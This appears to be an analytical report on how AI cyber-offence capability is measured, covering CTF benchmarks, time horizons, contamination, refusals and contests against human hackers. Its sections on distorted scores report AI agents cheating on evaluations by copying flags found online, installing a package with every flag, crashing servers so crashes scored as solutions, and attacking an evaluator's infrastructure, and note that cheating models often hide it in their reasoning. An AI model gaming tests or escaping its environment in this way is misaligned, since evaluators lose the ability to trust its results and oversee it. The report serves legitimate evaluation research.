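The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* allowed ten attempts rather than three, which should raise scores, so its 27% needs a different explanation. Its four models all scored between 17% and 27%, which the report takes as a sign of the limits of frontier models. The results for GPT-5.5 suggest that the limits were specific to those four. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, sometimes gave general advice on how to approach a challenge instead of trying to solve it, and counting those responses as failures measures the model's willingness as well as its skill.

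The last row of the table shows that a saturated set can become useful again under stricter rules. The developers of CT0 wanted to track a small model's progress, and allowing only one attempt at each short question kept scores low enough for improvement to show. As a result, their 56.1% can't be compared with any of the scores for whole challenges.

### OpenAI's set, from GPT-4o to retirement

OpenAI's own set had 172 challenges when the company tested GPT-4o in 2024. In July 2025, with the release of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI added more recent challenges and removed those that were "trivial or failed to test meaningful cyber capabilities". Scores from before and after that change are not comparable, because dropping easy challenges would lower a model's score even if its ability had not changed.

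| Date | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Tested on the old set of 172 challenges |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI introduces the revised set |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 27% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 76% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Same score as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI retires the set as saturated |

The two percentages come from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). Both models came out after the revision, and OpenAI presents the scores as a trend, so the scores are probably for the same challenges. But the post doesn't give the level of the challenges or the number of attempts.

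One difference over those three months is endurance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the company's first model trained to work coherently on one task over millions of tokens, far more text than it can take in at once. A model that no longer loses track halfway through long challenges will solve more of them, even if it has learned nothing new about hacking. For an evaluator, this is still a gain in capability, since long attacks also require endurance.

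The size of a jump in score depends on how the difficulty of the challenges is spread, so the later model was not necessarily nearly three times as dangerous. Suppose a model used to solve anything an expert could do in one hour and now solves anything an expert could do in two. This improvement raises its score by 60 percentage points if six of the ten challenges in a set take an expert between one and two hours, but by only ten points if one does. If the hardest challenge takes an expert 50 minutes, the same improvement doesn't change the score, because the model could already solve every challenge.

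OpenAI did not treat the jump as decisive either, and judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored 76%, was still below the High threshold. It changed the classification only with GPT-5.3-Codex, when the CTF score stayed the same.

GPT-5.3-Codex may have been better at the challenges than GPT-5.2-Codex despite that flat score. OpenAI reports no material change in "peak" performance, which is what pass@12 measures, and a model can become much more reliable without raising that score much. If its chance of solving a challenge on a single attempt rises from 30% to 90%, its chance of at least one success in twelve attempts rises only from 98.6% to practically 100%.

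OpenAI retired the set 13 months after GPT-5 scored 27% on it. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also retired CVE-Bench and adopted four public benchmarks and two internal ones. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the public benchmarks, which left little room for improvement from the start.

Harder targets were enough to make CTF-style tests informative again. Sandbox Bench, one of the new internal tests, consists of 22 challenges in which the model still has to recover a flag, but the vulnerabilities are in real software and all except one are zero-days. Astra solved ten of the challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, solved one.

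Outside testing of Astra also shows how an average can hide a weakness. On Irregular's set of short challenges, Astra's success rate was 100% in both vulnerability research and network attacks, but 52% in evading detection. GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 53% in evasion. The set has only 22 challenges and the test conditions may have changed, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. Still, the evasion results show no sign of the rapid progress seen in the other two skills, and an attacker on a well-monitored network would need all three.

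### The UK AI Security Institute's suite

AISI sorts its challenges into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The suite has 95 challenges, according to The Decoder, a news site. For the two easier levels, AISI has results for models from November 2022 onward, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. For the two harder levels, the results start with models from August 2025, and the limit is 50 million tokens.

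Within each pair of levels, the conditions have stayed fairly constant. Starting with GPT-5, AISI cut the number of runs per challenge on the easier levels from ten to five, which makes the averages less precise but doesn't bias them. The suite therefore shows change over time better than most of the other series. Comparisons between an easier level and a harder one are less reliable, because the model has 20 times the budget on the harder one.

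In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and until April 2025 none could complete an expert-level one. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. It did slightly better than Mythos Preview on AISI's CTF tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and The Decoder also put it just ahead at expert level. Press reports give the expert-level averages as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. This lead of 2.8 percentage points means little, because the two published figures for Mythos Preview, 73% and 68.6%, are 4.4 points apart. The results do support the conclusion that a second company had reached roughly the same level.

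#### From success rates to task lengths

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress in a way that depends less on the mix of challenges. The institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a suite of self-contained hacking exercises. It then calculates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

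In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate would multiply the horizon by almost three and the faster rate by almost six. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, but two models are too few to establish a new trend.

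The measure relies partly on estimates, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and had experts estimate the times for the rest. The suite also has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The suite has no longer tasks to show where these models would start to fail, so it can establish that their horizons are long, but not whether they are closer to 15 hours or 50.

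These perfect results seem inconsistent with averages of around 70% on expert-level challenges. The two analyses used different versions of Mythos Preview and may not have used exactly the same tasks. A task's length is also different from its difficulty. AI Security Institute researchers note that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. A time horizon of several hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can do everything an expert can do in that time.

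To keep horizons measurable, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple harness. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Because every model works under the same limits, the horizons are useful for tracking the trend, but they are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve. An attacker with money could give the model far more tokens and a better harness, so the horizon may be too low. It may instead be too high, because the suite leaves out the defenders an attacker would face.

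## What can distort a score

Some errors raise a CTF score and others lower it, sometimes in the same test. A model may have read the solution to one challenge during training, find the flag for another in a file the organiser forgot to delete, and refuse to attempt a third. These errors don't cancel out predictably, so researchers have tried to measure each one separately.

### Solutions already in the training data

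After a competition, players publish write-ups that explain how they solved each challenge and sometimes include the flag. A model trained on these write-ups may reproduce a published answer instead of solving the challenge, so this contamination raises scores.

*CTFusion* looked for the effect by entering models in five live contests in 2025, before anyone had published solutions. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. It also gave these six combinations 180 older challenges from NYU CTF Bench, again with three attempts per challenge at up to about $3 each. On average, they solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones, and every combination did at least twice as well on the old ones.

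Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because the new challenges may have been harder. The two groups have broadly similar ratings on CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, but a contest's overall rating is a crude guide to how hard its individual challenges are. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so the old challenges seem to have inflated the scores more than they distorted the ranking.

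The team also told two of the models to ignore anything they already knew about a challenge and rely on their own reasoning. With D-CIPHER, the models' combined total on the old set fell from 49 solves out of 360 to 35. This is weaker evidence because the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge, and nobody can check how far they obeyed it.

A blunter check is to take away the material a solver needs. *Beyond Success Rate* does this with BOTS v1, a public exercise from 2017 in which the solver investigates two attacks by searching a company's security logs. Without the logs, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, and GPT-5.6 Luna earned 13.1%. Guessing alone is unlikely to explain such large differences between models, though some answers may be easy to guess.

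### The same flaw in rewritten code

If a model has learned to recognise a challenge by its appearance, changing the appearance should lower its score. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capture the Flags* with a program that turns one Python challenge into 24 versions. The versions all behave identically and contain the same flaw, so the same basic attack works on each.

The team built families from 16 challenges, 14 from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench. It tested nine models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Some were tested at two reasoning settings, which made 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted every version five times with a limit of 200,000 tokens, for almost 25,000 runs in all.

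| Version of the code | Runs that found the flag |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names for all variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| One kind of irrelevant addition (loops, conditions, functions or comments) | 88.5–97.0% |
| All four kinds of addition | 64.0% |
| New names and all four kinds of addition | 55.7% |
| Any version after a tool has scrambled and compressed it | 22.9–28.8% |

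The models clearly didn't depend on familiar names. They probably weren't reciting remembered flags either, because rewriting the code doesn't change the flag, so a model that remembered the flags should have done well on the scrambled versions too.

The low scores for scrambled code still overstate the models' ability, because three of the 16 challenges require little more than running a script. The models solved those three almost every time in every version, which added about 19 percentage points to each score in the last row. Their success rate on the other thirteen was roughly 5–12%.

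Most of this drop came from the extra work the model had to do. In 97.9% of failed runs the model reached the token limit, and in only 1.1% did it use up its three guesses at the flag, so a higher limit would have let some runs succeed. Honarvar and colleagues also chose challenges that earlier models could already solve, so the 98% starting point was by design. Their results suggest that a score on short, tidy programs overstates what the same model would achieve on untidy code with the same token limit.

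### Flags without the intended attack

The scoring program accepts a correct flag regardless of how the agent got it. To find out how often this matters, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, reviewed the logs of 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges by six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Two AI judges checked where each flag first appeared and whether the agent had attacked the target by then. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 cases without seeing the judges' verdicts and mostly reached the same conclusions.

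Of the 1,056 flags the agents recovered, 72.9% followed an attack visible in the log. Human reviewers confirmed that agents had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning alone. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Counting only flags that followed a visible attack would lower each model's score by 17 to 23 percentage points and change the models' ranking. That correction is too harsh because it also excludes the flags that agents legitimately worked out by reasoning.

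Among the unsupported flags, 151 were exposed somewhere in the test environment and only 17 came from memory or an outside source. This count could understate contamination, because the method would miss a model that remembers how to solve a challenge and then carries out the remembered attack, which would leave a log that looks genuine.

Faulty test environments cause some of the shortcuts. In one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it found the organisers' solution online, which contained the flag. In an InterCode-CTF run, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download a file it needed, called the challenge "well-known" and stated the correct flag.

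Web access makes such shortcuts easier. When the *CTFusion* team added a search tool to D-CIPHER, the success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, about 62 more solves across the three models. The logs showed that agents copied a flag from an outside source in 63 cases and followed a published solution in eight. One agent installed a software package that contained every flag in the benchmark. The search tool may therefore have added very little real ability.

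*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports successful cheating in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs held by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This is far below the 31% of recovered Cybench flags for which Milner and colleagues found no support, but the two figures measure different things. CAISI counted solutions that models had looked up online, as a share of all attempts including failures, and most of its models were older. CAISI's cheating figure was 4.8% on its version of CVE-Bench, because several models overloaded the server until it crashed instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and the scoring program accepted the crashes as solutions. CAISI also saw every model guess at Cybench flags, but none guessed correctly.

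Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes broke the rules of a cyber test without being prompted to. Some searched for solutions online, and others attacked the machine that ran the test. More capable models did not break the rules more often. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a result, and to its knowledge none of its published scores include a successful cheat.

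### Weak set-ups and small budgets

A poor harness lowers a score, because a model can fail for lack of a tool that any attacker would give it. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, reported that a new harness raised the total on InterCode-CTF from 39 to 73 of the 100 tasks. The harness gave the model interactive tools and looked up relevant security knowledge at each stage of a challenge. Switching to a newer model, o1, added only 11 more tasks.

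*CTFusion* offers a cleaner comparison of two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, because it tested both with the same models, challenges, number of attempts and spending limit. On the old challenges, EnIGMA averaged 16.3% and D-CIPHER 12.6%, and EnIGMA did better with each of the three models. In the live contests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the same with both harnesses.

Evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do deliberately remove obstacles. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled. Open access lets an agent install software and read documentation, but it also lets the agent find published solutions, which can inflate its score. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise for cyber tests, in which agents may install software packages and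 visit approved sites.

Budget limits also lower scores, by different amounts for different models. *Beyond Success Rate* tests this on 39 Cybench challenges with three runs each. The agents could spend up to $2.10 per run and did not know about the limit. The paper then rescores the same runs, counting any that cost more than $0.80 as failures.

| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 |
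|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8 trails GPT-5.5 by 36 percentage points with the smaller budget and by 20 with the larger one. Random variation between runs can't explain the change, because both sets of scores come from the same runs.

A success rate also doesn't show how much the successes cost. The 117 runs cost $42 in total with GPT-5.5 and, in a later test, $95 with Claude Opus 4.8, which solved fewer challenges. DeepSeek v4 Flash came close to GPT-5.5's success rate by making many more tool calls, an average of 145 per run compared with 21. For an attacker with many targets, cost may matter as much as the success rate.

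Extra spending helped less on defensive tasks. On the log investigations in BOTS v1, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on these tasks with 93.9%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 81.0%. Contamination makes the absolute scores doubtful, but the reversed ranking is a reason not to treat a CTF score as a measure of defensive skill.

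### Refusals

A model that refuses a challenge normally gets the same zero as one that tries and fails. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it refused all 117 runs before using any tools. The same model earned 88.4% of the points on the defensive exercise. Its zero on Cybench measures Anthropic's safeguards and is no evidence about its hacking ability.

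OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% because it refused 106 of 117 runs. It found the flag in all of the other 11. After the testers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, Sol scored 87.2%. The comparison isn't controlled, since the second test took place about two weeks later and other things may have changed. GPT-5.6 Luna, a sister model, scored slightly lower after verification than before.

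Excluding refused runs can also distort a score. It would have given Sol 100%, compared with the 87.2% it achieved when it attempted nearly everything. Models may refuse harder challenges more often, and a run that ends in a late refusal might have failed anyway. To measure capability, an evaluator needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Testing with the safeguards on, and reporting refusals separately, shows what an ordinary customer can get from the model.

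### Partial progress and saturation

All-or-nothing scoring loses information when a test is too hard. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that no agent captured a final flag in preliminary runs of their ten DeepRed challenges, so a success rate would have put every model at zero. They therefore used public write-ups to divide each challenge into checkpoints, such as identifying a service or gaining a first foothold, and gave credit for each one reached.

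Ten lower-priced models each attempted every challenge three times, with at most 60 steps per run. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, four models completed 20–22%, and the weakest, Nemotron-3 Nano, completed 5%. Most progress came in the first 20 steps, after which agents tended to repeat failed commands or start again.

Grading for partial credit can also introduce errors. To assign it, one language model summarised each log and another graded the summary. The best pair of models agreed with human graders almost as well as the humans agreed with each other, but when one particular model wrote the summaries, every grading model did worse than chance. The checkpoints for partial credit also follow a published solution, so an agent that takes a different approach could lose credit.

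Partial credit can also make a model look closer to success than it is. If a challenge has six sequential steps and an agent has a 70% chance of completing each step it reaches, the agent completes 34% of the steps on average but finishes the whole challenge only 12% of the time. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a case in which agents averaged 0.41 out of 1 on the separate stages of an attack but completed the whole attack less than 6% of the time.

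Saturation hides differences between models at the top of the scale, just as scores of zero hide them at the bottom. The Stanford AI Index for 2026, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, warned that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI security testing, so it has an interest in making such a claim, but OpenAI's decision to retire its own CTF set is consistent with it.

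A benchmark can saturate well below 100% because some of its challenges don't work. *CTFusion* reports 21 challenges in NYU CTF Bench, about a tenth of the set, with missing files, incomplete material or set-up errors. Until someone repairs or removes such challenges, even a perfect solver will be marked as failing some of them, and a model whose score has levelled off at 90% may already have solved every working challenge.

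### Problems that no single fix removes

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) argues that security tests have a problem that most other AI tests don't. They measure the ability to break into systems, and the test is itself a system, so an agent that is good at finding flaws may find it easier to break the scoring software than the target. The test environment must therefore be more secure than the target, which is hard to achieve when the target is, for example, a carefully checked cryptographic library.

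AISI once mistakenly set up a challenge that was impossible to solve. A model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI acknowledges that it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest planting decoy strings where no honest solver would look, so that reproducing one reveals that an agent cheated. They also suggest spending a set budget, such as $10,000, on having agents attack the test environment before anyone relies on it. This gives evaluators a rough estimate of what cheating costs, but it doesn't guarantee that the test is secure, and a better model may be able to cheat for less.

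Fresh challenges reduce contamination but make scores harder to compare. A live contest ends, so next year's model can't be tested on it under the same conditions. The *CTFusion* team didn't have time to repeat its live runs often enough to calculate a margin of error. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a changing set, much as statisticians update the basket of goods behind a price index. They also suspect that training on the general format of CTF challenges raises scores even when a model hasn't seen the specific challenges.

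Evaluators also cannot simply delete the challenges that allow shortcuts. Milner and colleagues found that in 40% of the challenges with at least one recovered flag, some models attacked the target while others got the flag without a visible attack. Someone has to examine each run, and there seems to be no easy way to do it. The team tried a simple detector based on the command that had produced the flag, but it marked 28% of the genuine attacks and 29% of the unsupported flags as suspicious.

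Asking the model about cheating doesn't work well either. In AISI's tests, models that had tried to cheat described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI uses an automated monitor and human reviewers, but warns that the monitor can miss cases and that these methods may become less effective as models improve.

### What to check in a published score

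A reader can't repeat the test, but six details usually reveal which way a score is likely to be wrong.

| Detail | What to look for | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Task dates | Solutions that were public before the model's training data ended | Too high |
| Attempts | Several tries per challenge, with one success enough | Too high as a measure of reliability |
| Budget | A low limit on tokens, steps or money, and many runs that reached it | Too low |
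| Tools | A basic harness; or open web access without a review of the logs | Too low; or too high |
| Safeguards | Refusals counted as failures | Too low as a measure of capability |
| Margin of error | A small number of challenges, or no margin at all | Either way |

The margin of error is often larger than readers expect. *Beyond Success Rate* reports a score of 74.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the 39 Cybench challenges, with a 95% interval from 61.5% to 86.3%. The interval comes from repeatedly drawing 39 challenges at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and rescoring each draw. It is wide because a different selection of challenges could easily have suited the model better or worse. Running the same 39 more often would do little to narrow it.

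One model can be better than another even when their score intervals overlap. GPT-5.5's interval runs from 87.2% to 99.2% and DeepSeek v4 Flash's from 76.9% to 94.9%, but both models faced the same challenges, so a hard selection would have lowered both scores. Comparing them challenge by challenge gives GPT-5.5 a lead of 7.7 percentage points, with an interval from 1.7 to 15.4, so the lead is probably real although its size is uncertain.

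Evaluators often omit some of these details. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI discovered the difference only by reading the transcripts the others had posted.

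## Comparisons with human hackers

Entering a model in a contest alongside people makes its result easier to interpret. A score of 85% on a fixed set of challenges means little to someone who has never tried one, but from a contest they can learn that the model beat 90% of teams, for example, or kept up with the leaders for 15 minutes. The challenges are also new, so their solutions can't have been in the model's training data. Independent teams can enter their own agents, so an evaluator with a poor harness may learn from another team's entry that the models can do much more than its own tests showed.

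### Two contests in March 2025

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, invited AI teams to two contests run with Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the results. The first contest, AI vs. Humans, offered $7,500 in prizes and gave teams 48 hours for 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. None of the challenges required contacting another machine. Of 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one challenge. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, was an annual event with 62 challenges of more varied kinds. Of its 8,129 registered teams, 3,994 solved at least one.

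| Agent | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20, 20th place | 20 of 62, 859th place |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19, 21st | 5, 2,496th |
| FCT | 19, 30th | – |
| Imperturbable | 19, 33rd | – |
| Cyagent | 18, 34th | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14, 65th | – |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14, 66th | 2, 3,199th |
| Palisade's Aider | – | 3, 2,953rd |

CAI finished in the top 5% of registered teams in the first contest and close to the top 10% in the second, but more than half of the registered teams never solved anything. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, CAI was in the top 13% in the first contest and about the top 21% in the second.

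Outside entrants mattered most at Cyber Apocalypse. About two thirds of its challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its harness for that. Without CAI, whose developers had spent about 500 hours on their harness, the best AI agent would have solved five challenges instead of 20. Outsiders mattered less in the first contest. Palisade's largely off-the-shelf Claude Code solved as many challenges as any other agent, and so did an agent that one person had spent 17 hours designing.

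Neither the AI agents nor the human players were a representative sample. Palisade invited nine startups that specialise in AI hacking, and none accepted, though the startup behind CAI volunteered, so better agents may have existed. The human players ranged from casual participants to members of internationally ranked teams, and an agent's percentile depends heavily on how many beginners sign up.

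### How long the same task takes a person

Petrov and Volkov used the Cyber Apocalypse results to estimate a time horizon at a 50% chance of success, rather than the 80% AISI uses. They followed a method from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do.

The method needs a human time for each challenge. Hack The Box starts the clock when a participant first downloads the files or starts the target, stops it at the correct flag, and takes the median. The researchers then note which challenges AI solved and fit a curve to the results:

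chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

Based on times from the top 1% of human teams, the horizon was about 1.3 hours (78 minutes), according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, which takes the figure from the paper's graph. If *β* were 1, agents on the same curve would have an 80% chance of solving 20-minute challenges and a 20% chance of solving those that take just over five hours. Palisade's figure is a 50% horizon, so it can't be compared directly with AISI's 80% horizons. The abstract's claim that agents can "reliably solve" challenges that take a median participant up to an hour is also too strong, because a 50% chance of success is not reliable.

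The human times are rough. They are too long when the clock keeps running while a participant sleeps or works on another challenge, and too short when teammates share the work. People who give up have no finishing time, so the times for the hardest challenges come only from those good enough to solve them. Petrov and Volkov tried different cut-offs for who counts as an expert, and the estimates stayed within the same order of magnitude. That supports an estimate of "roughly an hour" for the agents of early 2025, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 60 minutes from 78.

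### Claude against students and professionals

Anthropic describes seven contests that it entered with its Claude models in 2025. Two were defence contests, in which each team protects its own network against live attackers.

| Contest | Level | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Western regional defence contest, qualifier | College | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF | High school | 32 of 41 challenges, 297th of 10,460 |
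| AI vs. Humans | Open | 19 of 20 challenges, 30th of 161 |
| Western regional defence contest, final | College | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF | Expert | No challenges solved |
| DEF CON qualifier | Expert | No challenges solved |
| Airbnb's contest | Technology companies | 15 of 30 challenges, 39th of about 180 |

The AI vs. Humans result is probably not independent of Palisade's, which lists an AI developer's entry, FCT, with the same place and number of flags as Claude. Claude placed lower than it could have partly because the researcher in charge was moving house and launched it 32 minutes late. Teams with equal numbers of flags are ranked by speed, and Anthropic calculates that Claude would have placed 22nd with the same flags if it had started on time.

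At Airbnb's contest, Claude solved 13 challenges within an hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days. It was very fast on the challenges it could solve, partly because Anthropic could run several copies at once, but extra time helped little with the rest. Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF, but about 70% of the teams there also solved none.

In the defence contests, Claude faced a live opponent, which jeopardy challenges lack. It had some advantages, since the attackers went easier on it in the qualifier and it did not have to protect physical equipment, such as security cameras, in the regional final. It also failed in ways that no student would. One server displayed an animated aquarium made of text characters to every visitor. The animation filled the model's working memory, and the harness replaced it with a summary that left out that Claude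 was trying to log in, which Claude never managed to do.

Anthropic tried again at the national final in April 2026, with up to 32 agents against ten teams of eight students. The agents came seventh of 11, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The two professionals who attacked Anthropic's team relied heavily on Anthropic's own Claude Code. They supervised it closely, and had reason to, because a colleague's agent had installed malicious software on the colleague's computer to see what the software did.

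### When human teams bring agents

A scoreboard ranking compares AI with people only if the people compete without AI. That was no longer the case at BSidesSF 2026, a San Francisco contest with 688 teams and 52 easy to medium challenges, according to *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026). The top ten teams had fully automated their work, 16 teams solved every challenge, and at least 25 teams solved each one. In 2025, only the winning team had come close to solving everything. An Include Security employee who competed in both years came fifth in 2025, playing alone, and estimated that they would have placed about 75th in 2026 without AI.

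With so many perfect scores, the ranking depended on speed. The winners ran several different models on each challenge, while a coordinating model passed useful findings between them. More money buys more of these parallel attempts. The employee used a $100-a-month subscription, a collection of standard tools and a one-sentence prompt. This set-up was far too slow for the top ten, but it solved almost every challenge with occasional steering. Its results are more informative about risk than the winners' place, because few attackers need to finish minutes ahead of a rival.

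Harder contests still distinguished stronger teams from weaker ones. Include Security reports that the models of early 2026 could not solve most challenges at events such as DEF CON on their own. In July 2026 an AI system that the Korean university KAIST helped to build entered the final of Codegate, an international contest in Seoul. It ranked 18th in the general division, which had 20 finalist teams, and second among the under-19s, according to 김 (2026), in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports that skill in combining several AI models decided who won, so the system was not competing against unaided people.

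Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 had separate groups for human-only and AI teams. The company's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that AI teams overall had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams. Among the top 5%, the ratio was 1.69. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. Teams chose their own group, so some of the gap may come from who signed up for each.

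In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for business teams, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered at least one account for an AI agent. The agents may have helped those teams reach the top, or strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents. The company acknowledges that it can't tell from its data which explanation is right. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of all flags, but that may understate AI's contribution, because a player can use a model to find a flag and submit it from an ordinary account.

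Some organisers have tried to keep their contests between humans. The Swiss university EPFL describes a strict ban on AI at LakeCTF, whose final takes place in person. According to *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (uzyn, 2026), the organisers of an April 2026 contest in Singapore worked hard to design challenges that models could not easily solve. A ban keeps AI-assisted results out of the human baseline, but choosing challenges because models fail at them will make AI look weaker than a neutral selection would.

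### Ten professionals on a working network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) describes a test closer to paid security work. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities in a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional could do up to ten hours of active work. The university agreed to the test, and its staff fixed the vulnerabilities that the testers found. The researchers gave the same task to six existing agents and to ARTEMIS, a new harness in which a supervising model directs others and a separate component checks their reports.

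Each valid vulnerability earned points for technical complexity and for severity. Severity was worth 8 points for a critical flaw and 5, 3, 2 or 1 for lesser ones. Complexity combined *D*, the difficulty of finding the flaw, with *E*, the difficulty of exploiting it:

- *D* + *E* if the tester exploited the flaw
- *D* − 0.2*E* if the tester only confirmed that it was there.

If *D* and *E* were both 5, for example, a critical flaw would earn 18 points with a working exploit and 12 without one.

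| Rank | Tester | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest-scoring professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

Three other agents found nothing because two refused the task and one stalled early on. ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. Its better version would have ranked second by severity alone, and third by either complexity alone or the number of valid reports.

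False reports were a clearer weakness. Eight of the ten professionals submitted none, while 18% of the reports from the better version of ARTEMIS and 45% from the GPT-5 version were wrong. The scoring formula doesn't deduct points for false reports, but a client would have to pay someone to check each one. They would matter less to an attacker, who would lose only the time spent trying to exploit a flaw that doesn't exist.

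Lin and colleagues emphasise that ARTEMIS can cost $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional. Neither price includes paying the researcher who watched the agents throughout.

The study also tested how well a CTF score predicts this kind of work. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the challenges with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, however, GPT-5 beat half of the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS but none when it ran in CyAgent. The Cybench scores gave no reason to expect this gap, because small, separate challenges barely test the planning and record-keeping that a harness needs for a network of thousands of machines.

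ARTEMIS missed vulnerabilities more because it didn't know where to look than because it lacked technical skill. When the team gave it hints of varying detail about four vulnerabilities that people had found and it had missed, it found each one at least once. It also struggled with anything that required a graphical display, and so missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. Yet it exploited an old server that every professional had given up on because modern browsers would not open its page.

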